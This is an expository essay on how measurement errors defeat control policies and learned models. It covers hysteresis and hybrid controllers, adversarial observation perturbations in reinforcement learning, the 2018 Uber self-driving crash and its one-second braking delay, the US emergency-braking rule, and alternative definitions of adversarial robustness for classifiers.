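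*Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, 2006) proved that measurement errors can keep a vehicle close to the dividing line if it starts close enough. This holds however small the limit on the errors, provided they come at the wrong moments. The theorem covers any policy that chooses its action from the current measurement alone, whether the policy is continuous or jumps.

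A smooth policy is no safer here. In the tree example, suppose each reading can be off by up to 1 cm. In the worst case, a jumping policy can crash from any start within 1 cm of the center, a band 2 cm wide. A smooth policy with *L* = 1 can crash from a band at least 3.3 cm wide, because it also responds too weakly just outside the 2 cm band.

Sontag draws a stronger conclusion for the many systems whose velocity depends linearly on the commands. If a discontinuous policy without memory can stabilize such a system despite small measurement errors, then so can a policy that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. So when no such smooth policy can stabilize the system, discontinuity alone can't make a policy robust to these errors.

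### How memory makes the choice stick

The remedy is for the policy to remember its choice. In Sontag's version, the policy holds each choice for a minimum time before measuring again. Suppose readings are wrong by at most 2 cm and the car moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second. At worst, the car starts 2 cm to the right of center and the policy chooses left. After 0.08 seconds, the car has moved 4 cm and is 2 cm to the left of center. From then on, the measurement error is too small to make the car appear to be on the right.

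The holding time must be long enough for the car to move farther than the measurement errors, but short enough for the controller to respond to real changes. In *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors* (1999), Sontag proved that this approach works for any system that some policy can stabilize. A controller with a clock can bring such a system close to the target from any bounded set of starting points, provided the measurement errors are small enough.

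Hysteresis uses distance instead of time. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 keeps its last setting between those temperatures, so it does not switch back and forth at 20. A car can likewise store its chosen side and change that choice only when a reading places the car well over on the other side. Control engineers call such controllers hybrid, because they combine continuous movement with a stored choice that changes in jumps.

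If each reading can be wrong by up to 3 cm in either direction, a car on the center line can produce readings from 3 cm left to 3 cm right. The car keeps its last choice between the two switching points, so they must be more than 6 cm apart to rule out repeated switching. De Priester and colleagues require only that the gap be wider than the largest error, which isn't enough if errors can go both ways.

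Their method, HyRL, adds hysteresis to a learned policy:

1. It trains an ordinary policy and finds the states near which the vehicle's path splits.
2. It divides the states into two regions there and extends each region into the other, so that they overlap.
3. It trains a separate policy for each region.
4. In use, it keeps the current policy until the vehicle appears to leave that policy's region.

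Neither policy has to learn a jump, so each can be smooth. The researchers repeated the simulations with the same noise, and vehicles that started at the center now passed the obstacle. Those that started 0.055 units from the center went left or right depending on the stored choice, so the same measured position can lead to opposite actions that are both correct.

Sanfelice and colleagues had designed a similar controller in 2006 that used no learning. It scores each route around an obstacle and changes routes only when the other one scores better by a set margin. When noise pushed a simulated vehicle toward the obstacle, the controller switched routes and the vehicle reached the target. The controller in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) instead switches between heading for the target and avoiding obstacles, and uses hysteresis to prevent endless switching. *Supervising a Family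 of Hybrid Controllers for Robust Global Asymptotic Stabilization*, by Sanfelice, Teel and Goebel, extends the approach to a supervisor that chooses among several hybrid controllers.

### Why a decision has no guaranteed deadline

Memory lets a controller keep to a choice, but the controller still has to make that choice first. Lamport's principle states that no device can guarantee to make "a discrete decision based upon an input having a continuous range of values" within a fixed time. Lamport named it after Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally distant bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

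Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and an ass that starts at either bale stays there. If the ass's position after an hour varies continuously with where it started, then some starting positions must leave it between the bales. The same is true after a day or a week. The argument assumes only that physical systems behave continuously, so it applies however the ass decides.

A rule for undecided cases, such as "stop if in doubt", doesn't avoid the problem, because the driver must then decide whether there is doubt. Random noise doesn't avoid it either. Vibrations prevent anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but if the ball lands at a random position, the vibrations are as likely to keep it balanced as to knock it off.

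The same problem arises when a computer converts a continuous signal into a 0 or a 1. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, a circuit can stay near 2.5 volts, and different parts of the computer may then read different values. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that this lasts for time *t* falls exponentially with *t*, just as the collision band shrinks exponentially with *T*. If the probability falls by a factor of *e* every nanosecond, 100 nanoseconds reduce it by a factor of about 10⁴³. Designers therefore give the circuit a little extra time to settle, which makes failure far less likely than an ordinary hardware fault.

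Physically, a jump in a computer's output is an extremely steep continuous change. Electronics settle so much faster than a car moves that this change leaves only a negligible collision band.

People decide much more slowly. Lamport suggests that a driver at a railway crossing might start to cross, hesitate and switch several times between brake and accelerator, although crossing at once or waiting would have been safe. He did not know whether such indecision causes a fatal accident "once in an eon or once a year", because investigators had never looked for it.

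## Reinforcement learning with perturbed observations

Small sensor errors can make a self-driving car crash if they come at the wrong moments. Researchers in reinforcement learning study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the error at every step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced the standard formulation of this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

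An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual model of a reinforcement learning task. At each step the policy sees the state *s* and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. In the adversarial version, the adversary shows the policy a state ν(*s*) from a permitted set *B*(*s*), usually all states within ε of *s*. The policy π then chooses its action from what it sees:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)).$$

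The reward and the next state still depend on the true state. Tampering with a robot's position sensor can mislead the robot without changing its actual position, so the right action is always the one for the true state. The policy may not be able to identify that action, because a falsified reading can look exactly like a genuine reading from another state.

### An example with no best policy

Zhang and colleagues showed with a small example that there may be no best policy. Three states form a circle, and the policy can either stay or move on to the next state. Moving on from state 1 earns 1, staying in state 2 or 3 earns 1, and every other choice earns nothing. (The paper's list of transitions differs slightly from this description, but its calculated values match the description.) Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, so earning 1 at every step forever is worth 100. The adversary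 can show the policy any of the three states at any time.

Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which earns 100 from every starting state. An adversary can make this policy always take the wrong action by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The table shows how much each policy earns against its worst adversary.

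| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore what they see, so the adversary can't affect them.

No policy is best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from state 2 and at least 50 from state 1. To earn 100 from state 2, it must choose to stay whatever observation the adversary shows it, but then it earns nothing from state 1. An engineer therefore has to decide how much each starting state matters. If all three are equally likely, always staying earns 66.7 on average and tossing a coin earns 50.

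Zhang and colleagues also proved that the return a policy loses to the adversary is at most a constant times the largest difference between its action probabilities in a state and in a permitted perturbation of that state. Their training method therefore penalizes such differences, much as TRADES does for classifiers. However, the bound limits only the loss caused by the adversary. The policy that always stays has no such loss, but it gets no return from state 1 because it makes an invariance error there at every step.

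### Excluding the states where the best action changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such conflicts are exceptional. Their paper extends work they presented in 2024. They observed that in practice a perturbed observation usually calls for the same action as the original, and they built this into the model. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action in *s*, written *a*\*(*s*), is the one with the highest *Q*\*. The intrinsic neighborhood of *s* contains only the permitted perturbations that leave this action unchanged:

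$$B^*(s) = \{\, s' \in B(s) : a^*(s') = a^*(s) \,\}.$$

If the adversary must stay within this neighborhood, the policy that is optimal without an adversary is also optimal under attack. It takes the best action for the observed state, which is also the best action for the true state, so the adversary can't reduce its reward. No other policy can do better, because the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged.

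In the three-state example, the adversary could then confuse states 2 and 3 but could not make either look like state 1, so the ordinary best policy would earn 100 again. The definition removes the conflict, just as Suggala and colleagues removed it for classifiers by counting only perturbations that preserve the correct label. Real sensor faults are not limited by this restriction, so the argument depends on how many of them it excludes.

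Li and colleagues proved that the two neighborhoods differ only for states within ε of a state where several actions tie for best, or within ε of certain jumps in *Q*\*. They say such ties almost never occur in most complex tasks, and they estimate that the neighborhoods differ for a share of states of about ε^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

That estimate fits isolated ties, which are rare. If *Q*\* varies continuously over a connected range of states, the best action can change only at a tie, so the ties must form an unbroken boundary between the region where one action is best and the region where another is. Suppose there are ten dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01 in each. The states within ε of a single point make up about 10⁻¹⁷ of the total, while those within ε of a flat boundary across the middle make up 2%. In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, even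 a nearly perfect policy can be attacked on a set of states of size 2ε. Their estimate is more plausible for video games, where the possible screens may be separate enough that no such boundary runs between them.

A small share of states can still matter. A controller that acts 50 times a second and visits all states equally often would enter a set containing 0.1% of them every 20 seconds on average. One mistake near a tie does little harm because both actions are almost equally good there, but an adversary can repeat the mistake until, for example, a car that started near the center line hits the tree. The collision band in front of the tree is also a tiny share of all starting positions.

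*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) keeps the difficult states and gives the policy a memory to track which true states are possible. The policy then takes the action with the best worst-case value across those states. Suppose a sensor reads 5 and can be wrong by up to 2, so the robot's true position is between 3 and 7. If the robot moves at most 1 per step, its next position is between 2 and 8. A new reading of 8 implies a position between 6 and 10, which narrows the range to between 6 and 8. In the three-state example, a policy that knew its starting state could ignore the adversary, count its own moves and earn 100 from every start. Without that knowledge, planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, because the worst-case state it plans for may be up to 2ε from the true one.

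### Why the best policy is hard to learn

Ordinary training usually doesn't produce robust policies, though it should if the ordinary best policy is also robust. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of average error in training. Deep Q-learning, a common method, trains a network to estimate *Q*\* by minimizing that average. Suppose states run from 0 to 1 and the network picks the wrong action only on 100 evenly spaced slivers, each 0.00001 wide. The network is wrong in 0.1% of states, but an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can shift the observation of any state into a sliver. The group's training framework, CAR-RL, therefore targets the largest errors instead of the average. On four Atari video games, agents trained this way scored about the same with and without attacks.

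The same group then examined methods that adjust the policy directly. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training, which maximizes the normal return, with robust training, which maximizes the return under the most damaging adversary. The researchers trained each simulated robot 17 times with each method and reported the median result. They tested each policy against six attacks, from random noise to the learned adversary of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which finds damaging perturbations by trial and error. The worst return in the table is the lowest average return under any of the six attacks. The table also includes BARPO, the group's own method.

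| Task | Normal return: standard | Robust | BARPO | Worst return: standard | Robust | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 3,684 | 79 | 1,001 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 4,732 | 336 | 1,270 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,837 | −213 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 5,024 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 2,825 |

Compared with standard training, robust training lowered the normal return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, but it raised the worst return on all four.

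Li and colleagues blame the training process for this loss, because in their restricted model both kinds of training have the same best policy. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the score of fragile policies but barely affects robust ones. If the path from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, the adversary makes those policies score worse than the poor one, so training stops before reaching the good one. In a toy task with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

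One Hopper result supports this explanation. An attack meant to harm the robustly trained policy raised its average return from 2,101 to 3,156. A policy that does better when its observations are falsified is probably far from the best available.

BARPO trains against a less destructive adversary, which chooses the perturbation that most changes the policy's action probabilities instead of the one that most reduces the return. A changed action often does little harm, so fragile policies keep more of their return and the valleys become shallower. BARPO also mixes in the standard objective to keep the return on unperturbed observations high.

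BARPO beat robust training on both measures in all four tasks, so robust training had failed to find policies that were better in both respects. The difference was largest on a simulated humanoid, where the normal return was 5,227 with standard training, 551 with robust training and 6,615 with BARPO. Under the most damaging of the four attacks used there, BARPO earned 6,031, compared with 910 for standard training.

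Some conflict between normal and worst returns remained with BARPO, which has a setting for how much weight robustness gets. On Ant, the lowest of three settings gave a normal return of 5,596 and a worst return of 439, while the highest gave 5,024 and 2,825. On HalfCheetah, the lowest setting gave 5,133 and 749, and the highest gave 3,843 and 3,436. Better training might remove this tradeoff too, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, because it covers only perturbations that preserve the best action. The attacks in these experiments could use any perturbation within a fixed budget.

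### Smoothing in robots and in video games

A smoothness penalty can also improve both normal performance and robustness without a special adversary. Li and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues found this for two common learning algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020).

The 2025 comparison also tested the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues and provides similar evidence. With the penalty, the normal return rose from 3,081 to 3,518 on Hopper, from 4,662 to 4,875 on Walker2d and from 5,227 to 6,315 on the humanoid. It fell from 5,048 to 4,780 on HalfCheetah and barely changed on Ant. The worst return rose on all four smaller robots. Most of the changes in normal return are small compared with the variation between attempts. The exception is the humanoid, where Zhang and colleagues also found a gain in 2020.

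Evidence from video games is less favorable. The concern there is generalization, or performing well in conditions that differ from training. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) classifies these differences by the part of the task that changes, such as the rewards, the physics or the observations.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared adversarial perturbations of the game screen with natural changes to it, measuring how similar each altered screen looked to the original and how much it affected the agent's performance. According to *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), the results show that certified adversarial training, which uses calculated bounds on the network's outputs, limits generalization. An agent can thus resist every perturbation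 within the size limit used in training and still perform badly after an ordinary change outside that limit.

In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz looked for the cause by measuring which pixels an agent is most sensitive to. For each screen, Korkmaz calculated the direction of change that would most quickly turn the agent away from its chosen action, then combined these directions over ten episodes of a game into one overall pattern of sensitivity. Certified training, by a version of Zhang and colleagues' method, had moved the weak points to different pixels instead of removing them, and the agents' sensitivity fluctuated far more over time than that of ordinary agents.

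This measure doesn't distinguish harmful sensitivity from useful sensitivity. In *Pong*, an agent must react to a ball that covers only a few pixels, so it should be very sensitive to those pixels. A full test would also check whether the agent changes its action when the ball really moves.

Smoothing may have helped the simulated robots more because a walking robot's best action usually changes gradually. A game agent instead chooses from a short list of moves, and the position of one small object can determine which move is right.

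## Delayed emergency braking in the 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, failed to brake hard when Elaine Herzberg entered its lane, and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking because they feared it would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

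### From first detection to emergency

The car was a modified Volvo that detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" and predicted where it would go. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
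|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The classification changes to "vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
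| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification changes to "other"; the object is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The classification changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

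The car slowed slightly before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The system took 4.4 seconds to recognize the danger after it first detected Herzberg. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

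The changing classifications were sensitivity errors, because the correct classification stayed the same. They led to an invariance error, in which the car kept going when the correct action had changed to braking.

### One second without braking

In ordinary driving, the software adjusted speed and steering gradually. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a car braking at the 5 m/s³ limit takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

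When the system detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator could take over during the delay, but no alert sounded when it began.

If the danger remained after the one-second delay and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It never braked hard only to make a collision less severe.

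Waiting made the second outcome much more likely. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, judging by the recorded speeds. Stopping in that distance would have required decelerating at about 8.4 m/s², above Uber's limit but below the 9 m/s² that the police estimated the car could achieve on that road. One second later, less than 4 metres remained, and stopping would have required about 46 m/s².

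Engineers wrote the braking delay into the software. It did not come from a Lipschitz limit on a trained policy, and it even introduced a jump in the car's behavior. The car could respond immediately to a hazard that required a deceleration of 6.9 m/s², but it waited one second before braking if the hazard required 7.1 m/s².

The jerk limit resembles the smoothing methods used in robots more closely than action suppression does. It is a Lipschitz constant for deceleration as a function of time, and the CAPS penalty on differences between successive actions serves a similar purpose. Like action suppression, all these methods discourage or delay a sharp change of action without first checking whether the situation calls for one.

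Delay can be reasonable. With hysteresis, for example, a controller that has chosen one safe way around an obstacle keeps to it despite noise. Uber's action suppression, however, kept the car on a course that was safe only if the alarm was false.

### How much the delay mattered

Removing the one-second wait would have made little difference on its own. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would have hit at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39, depending on how hard it was already slowing for its turn. Also raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ would have cut the impact speed to about 22 or 23 mph, and the car's kinetic energy to about a third of what it was at 39 mph. Either improvement would also have required Uber to let the car brake for a collision it could not prevent.

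The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the braking prevented the collision by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

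Recognizing Herzberg earlier would have helped most. Uber replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. According to Uber, this would have prevented the crash.

### The official cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than action suppression. She failed to monitor them because she was visually distracted by her cell phone throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person standing near the lane from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have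 had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. The agency attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

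The NTSB separately found that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

A one-second delay in braking is much more dangerous if nobody is watching the road. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies in which the car delayed braking, yet a few months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

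### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had removed action suppression, after first shortening the delay and checking the effects. The new software braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and its jerk limit was 20 m/s³, four times the old limit. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving.

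The updated software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. These changes addressed the unreliable perception that can make sharp responses risky.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, Uber said hard braking for false alarms had not increased. This suggests the delay was unnecessary, at least once perception had improved. But the evidence comes from Uber itself and from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where the cars drove at up to 25 mph. The Tempe car was traveling at almost twice that speed.

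### The danger of braking for nothing

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Suppose one car follows another 20 metres behind, both at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The first brakes to a stop, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car covers 30 metres before it starts to slow, so it hits the first.

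Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false braking, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason, so it is unclear how many of the collisions smoother braking would have prevented.

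A short delay can remove many false alarms. Suppose a system checks for hazards ten times a second and wrongly reports a hazard in one of every 100,000 checks. If it braked at every report, it would brake for nothing about once every three hours. If it waited for two reports in a row and the errors were independent, it would brake for nothing about once in 30 years of continuous driving, and it would brake for real hazards a tenth of a second later. But real errors often persist from one check to the next. If the sensors mistake a metal plate on the road for an obstacle, they may do so throughout the approach, and then waiting even a full second doesn't help.

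### How the US rule tests for both errors

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US regulation adopted in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and sets separate tests for failure to brake and for unnecessary braking.

In the tests for missed braking, the car must not touch the object in front of it. It must avoid a stopped vehicle at any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing the road at car speeds up to 60 km/h. Outside these tests, the system must operate at speeds up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians.

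In the tests for false braking, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks, and then between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system must not add 0.25 *g* or more, about 2.5 m/s², to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

This approach avoids the flaw in Uber's design. The standard limits deceleration only where braking would be wrong, and it sets no maximum jerk for real emergencies. A car that responds gently to everything would fail because it would hit the dummy, and a car that brakes at every metal object would also fail.

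The tests cover few situations, however. Both false-braking tests are run in daylight. No test takes place in rain or fog or on a wet track, and the car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign, so the tests can't reveal false braking in those conditions. The pedestrian tests also don't cover Herzberg's crossing. She came from the left, at night, in front of a car traveling at about 70 km/h, but the dummy crosses from the left only in daylight and at car speeds of up to 60 km/h.

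Avoiding collisions at higher speeds also makes false alarms harder to prevent. A car braking at 9 m/s² needs about 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h but 27 metres from 80 km/h. At the higher speed, the system must decide at about four times the distance, when its sensors capture less detail and the driver may still be about to brake.

Manufacturers have objected to the rule since 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the head of the manufacturers' trade association predicted the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issued the rule, estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

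Most manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031, in an announcement titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA cited preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Those cars braked too little, but the agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so how often cars brake unnecessarily and how much harm that does remain open questions in the rulemaking.

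Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to install it on nearly all their light vehicles. But a car with such a system may still fail the new tests, which are stricter than any current requirement for manufacturers.

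## Requirements that allow the output to change when it should

The US braking rule works because its writers could specify when a car must brake and when it must not. For most tasks, nobody can specify the equivalent conditions, so engineers instead require the output to stay constant within a fixed ball around each input. Researchers have proposed several replacements for the ball, but each requires some knowledge of where or how the correct output changes.

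### Comparing each prediction with the truth at the same point

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from a paradox in adversarial training: the true probabilities are not the best solution to the usual training objective. Suppose a blurry photograph has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version has a 70% probability. The objective trains the network to answer 90% for both, so it penalizes a network that correctly answers 70% for the altered version.

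Let *p*(*x*) be the true label probabilities at an input *x*, *q*(*x*) the network's predicted probabilities, and *B*(*x*) the set of permitted perturbed inputs. The usual robust error is the average over inputs of

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Pang and colleagues' self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, is the average of

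$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big).$$

SCORE differs only in comparing the prediction at the perturbed point with the truth at that same point. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero. Counting wrong labels instead of comparing probabilities turns SCORE into the current-label error.

The two errors are closely related if one replaces KL with a true distance, for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let *C* be the average over inputs of the largest distance between *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x′*) within the ball. It measures how fast the true probabilities change and doesn't depend on the network. Pang and colleagues proved that

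$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C.$$

The upper bound follows from applying the triangle inequality to *q*(*x′*), *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x′*). The lower bound implies that SCORE can be zero only if the usual error equals *C*. Pushing the usual error below *C* makes the network smoother than the truth.

In another example on the interval from −1 to 1, again with a budget of 0.1, the correct label is "positive" only between −0.1 and 0.1. If distance is the difference in the probability of "positive", *C* is 20%, because a perturbation can change the correct label of every input between −0.2 and 0.2. The perfect rule has a usual error of 20% and a SCORE of zero. A rule that always returns "negative" has a usual error of 10%, but its SCORE is 20%.

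Pang and colleagues observed the same effect during training on a one-dimensional task with known probabilities, where *C* was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 steps. Once the usual error dropped below *C*, it kept falling while SCORE rose.

Minimizing SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change around each input. A training photograph comes with one label and no information about similar images, and Pang and colleagues found that estimates of these changes were too noisy to use. They therefore relied on the upper bound and minimized the usual error, using squared error instead of KL to measure it. This proxy still compares the prediction for the altered image with the original label. Nobody can calculate *C* for photographs either, so the theory gives a reason to stop training early but no way to work out when.

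The proxy did improve results. On CIFAR-10, with a million generated training images, a network trained with TRADES and squared error reached 88.6% standard accuracy and 61.0% robust accuracy, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for an earlier method with the same network design. Part of the gain probably came from weaker smoothing. When Pang and colleagues lowered the strength of TRADES's smoothness penalty from 6 to 3, standard accuracy rose from 86.6% to 88.6% while robust accuracy barely changed.

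These tests can't detect invariance errors, because Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes within the ball. Under that assumption, SCORE corrects the network's probabilities near the boundary but does not change the required label.

### A different radius for each example

Another approach keeps the ball but changes its size. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, require a classifier to keep its label constant only within the largest ball where the Bayes classifier's label is constant. The Bayes classifier always meets this requirement, so its robust error equals its ordinary error. The intrinsic neighborhoods used in reinforcement learning similarly exclude perturbations that change the best action.

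They also proved that, for some data with a gap between the classes, a fixed radius slightly above the safe limit makes the best robust classifier disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs.

Even a safe fixed radius can be a poor choice. In an example with four points, the left pair has a negative point at height 0.9 below a positive one at 1.1, and the right pair has a negative point at 0.9 below a positive one at 2. The left pair limits a fixed radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies that requirement, but it passes needlessly close to the negative point on the right, where there is room for a radius of 0.55.

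Because nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real data, Chowdhury and Urner estimate each radius as a constant *c* times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If *c* is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels never overlap. In the four-point example, *c* = 1/2 gives radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, so the boundary has to rise toward the right.

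Chowdhury and Urner proved that adding random points from these balls to the training data preserves the accuracy of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example. The proof assumes that every input has one correct label, and the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The estimated radius can be much too large for images. With *c* = 1/2, every MNIST training digit gets an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.37, but changes of 0.3 can turn one digit into another. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance of 0.212 gives a radius of 27/255, slightly more than the 25/255 that reliably misled people. A smaller *c* would help, but choosing it takes the same human judgment as choosing a fixed budget.

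### Weaker training near the boundary

Some methods change the training rather than the definition of robustness. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary unnecessarily far from the training examples in some directions. Their method, HAT, reduces this excess by adding deliberately mislabeled examples to the training data. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also aims for moderate margins.

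Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT improves accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists less favorable figures. For the same type of network on CIFAR-100, HAT has 59.2% standard accuracy and 23.8% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% for ordinary adversarial training. The numbers come from different experiments, so the small loss of robustness may not be real.

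Researchers had disagreed about whether training should put more or less emphasis on images near the boundary. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by identifying images that a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could push across the network's boundary. Weakening or removing the perturbations on these images during training barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved standard accuracy. But weakening the perturbations on all the other images removed much of the robustness.

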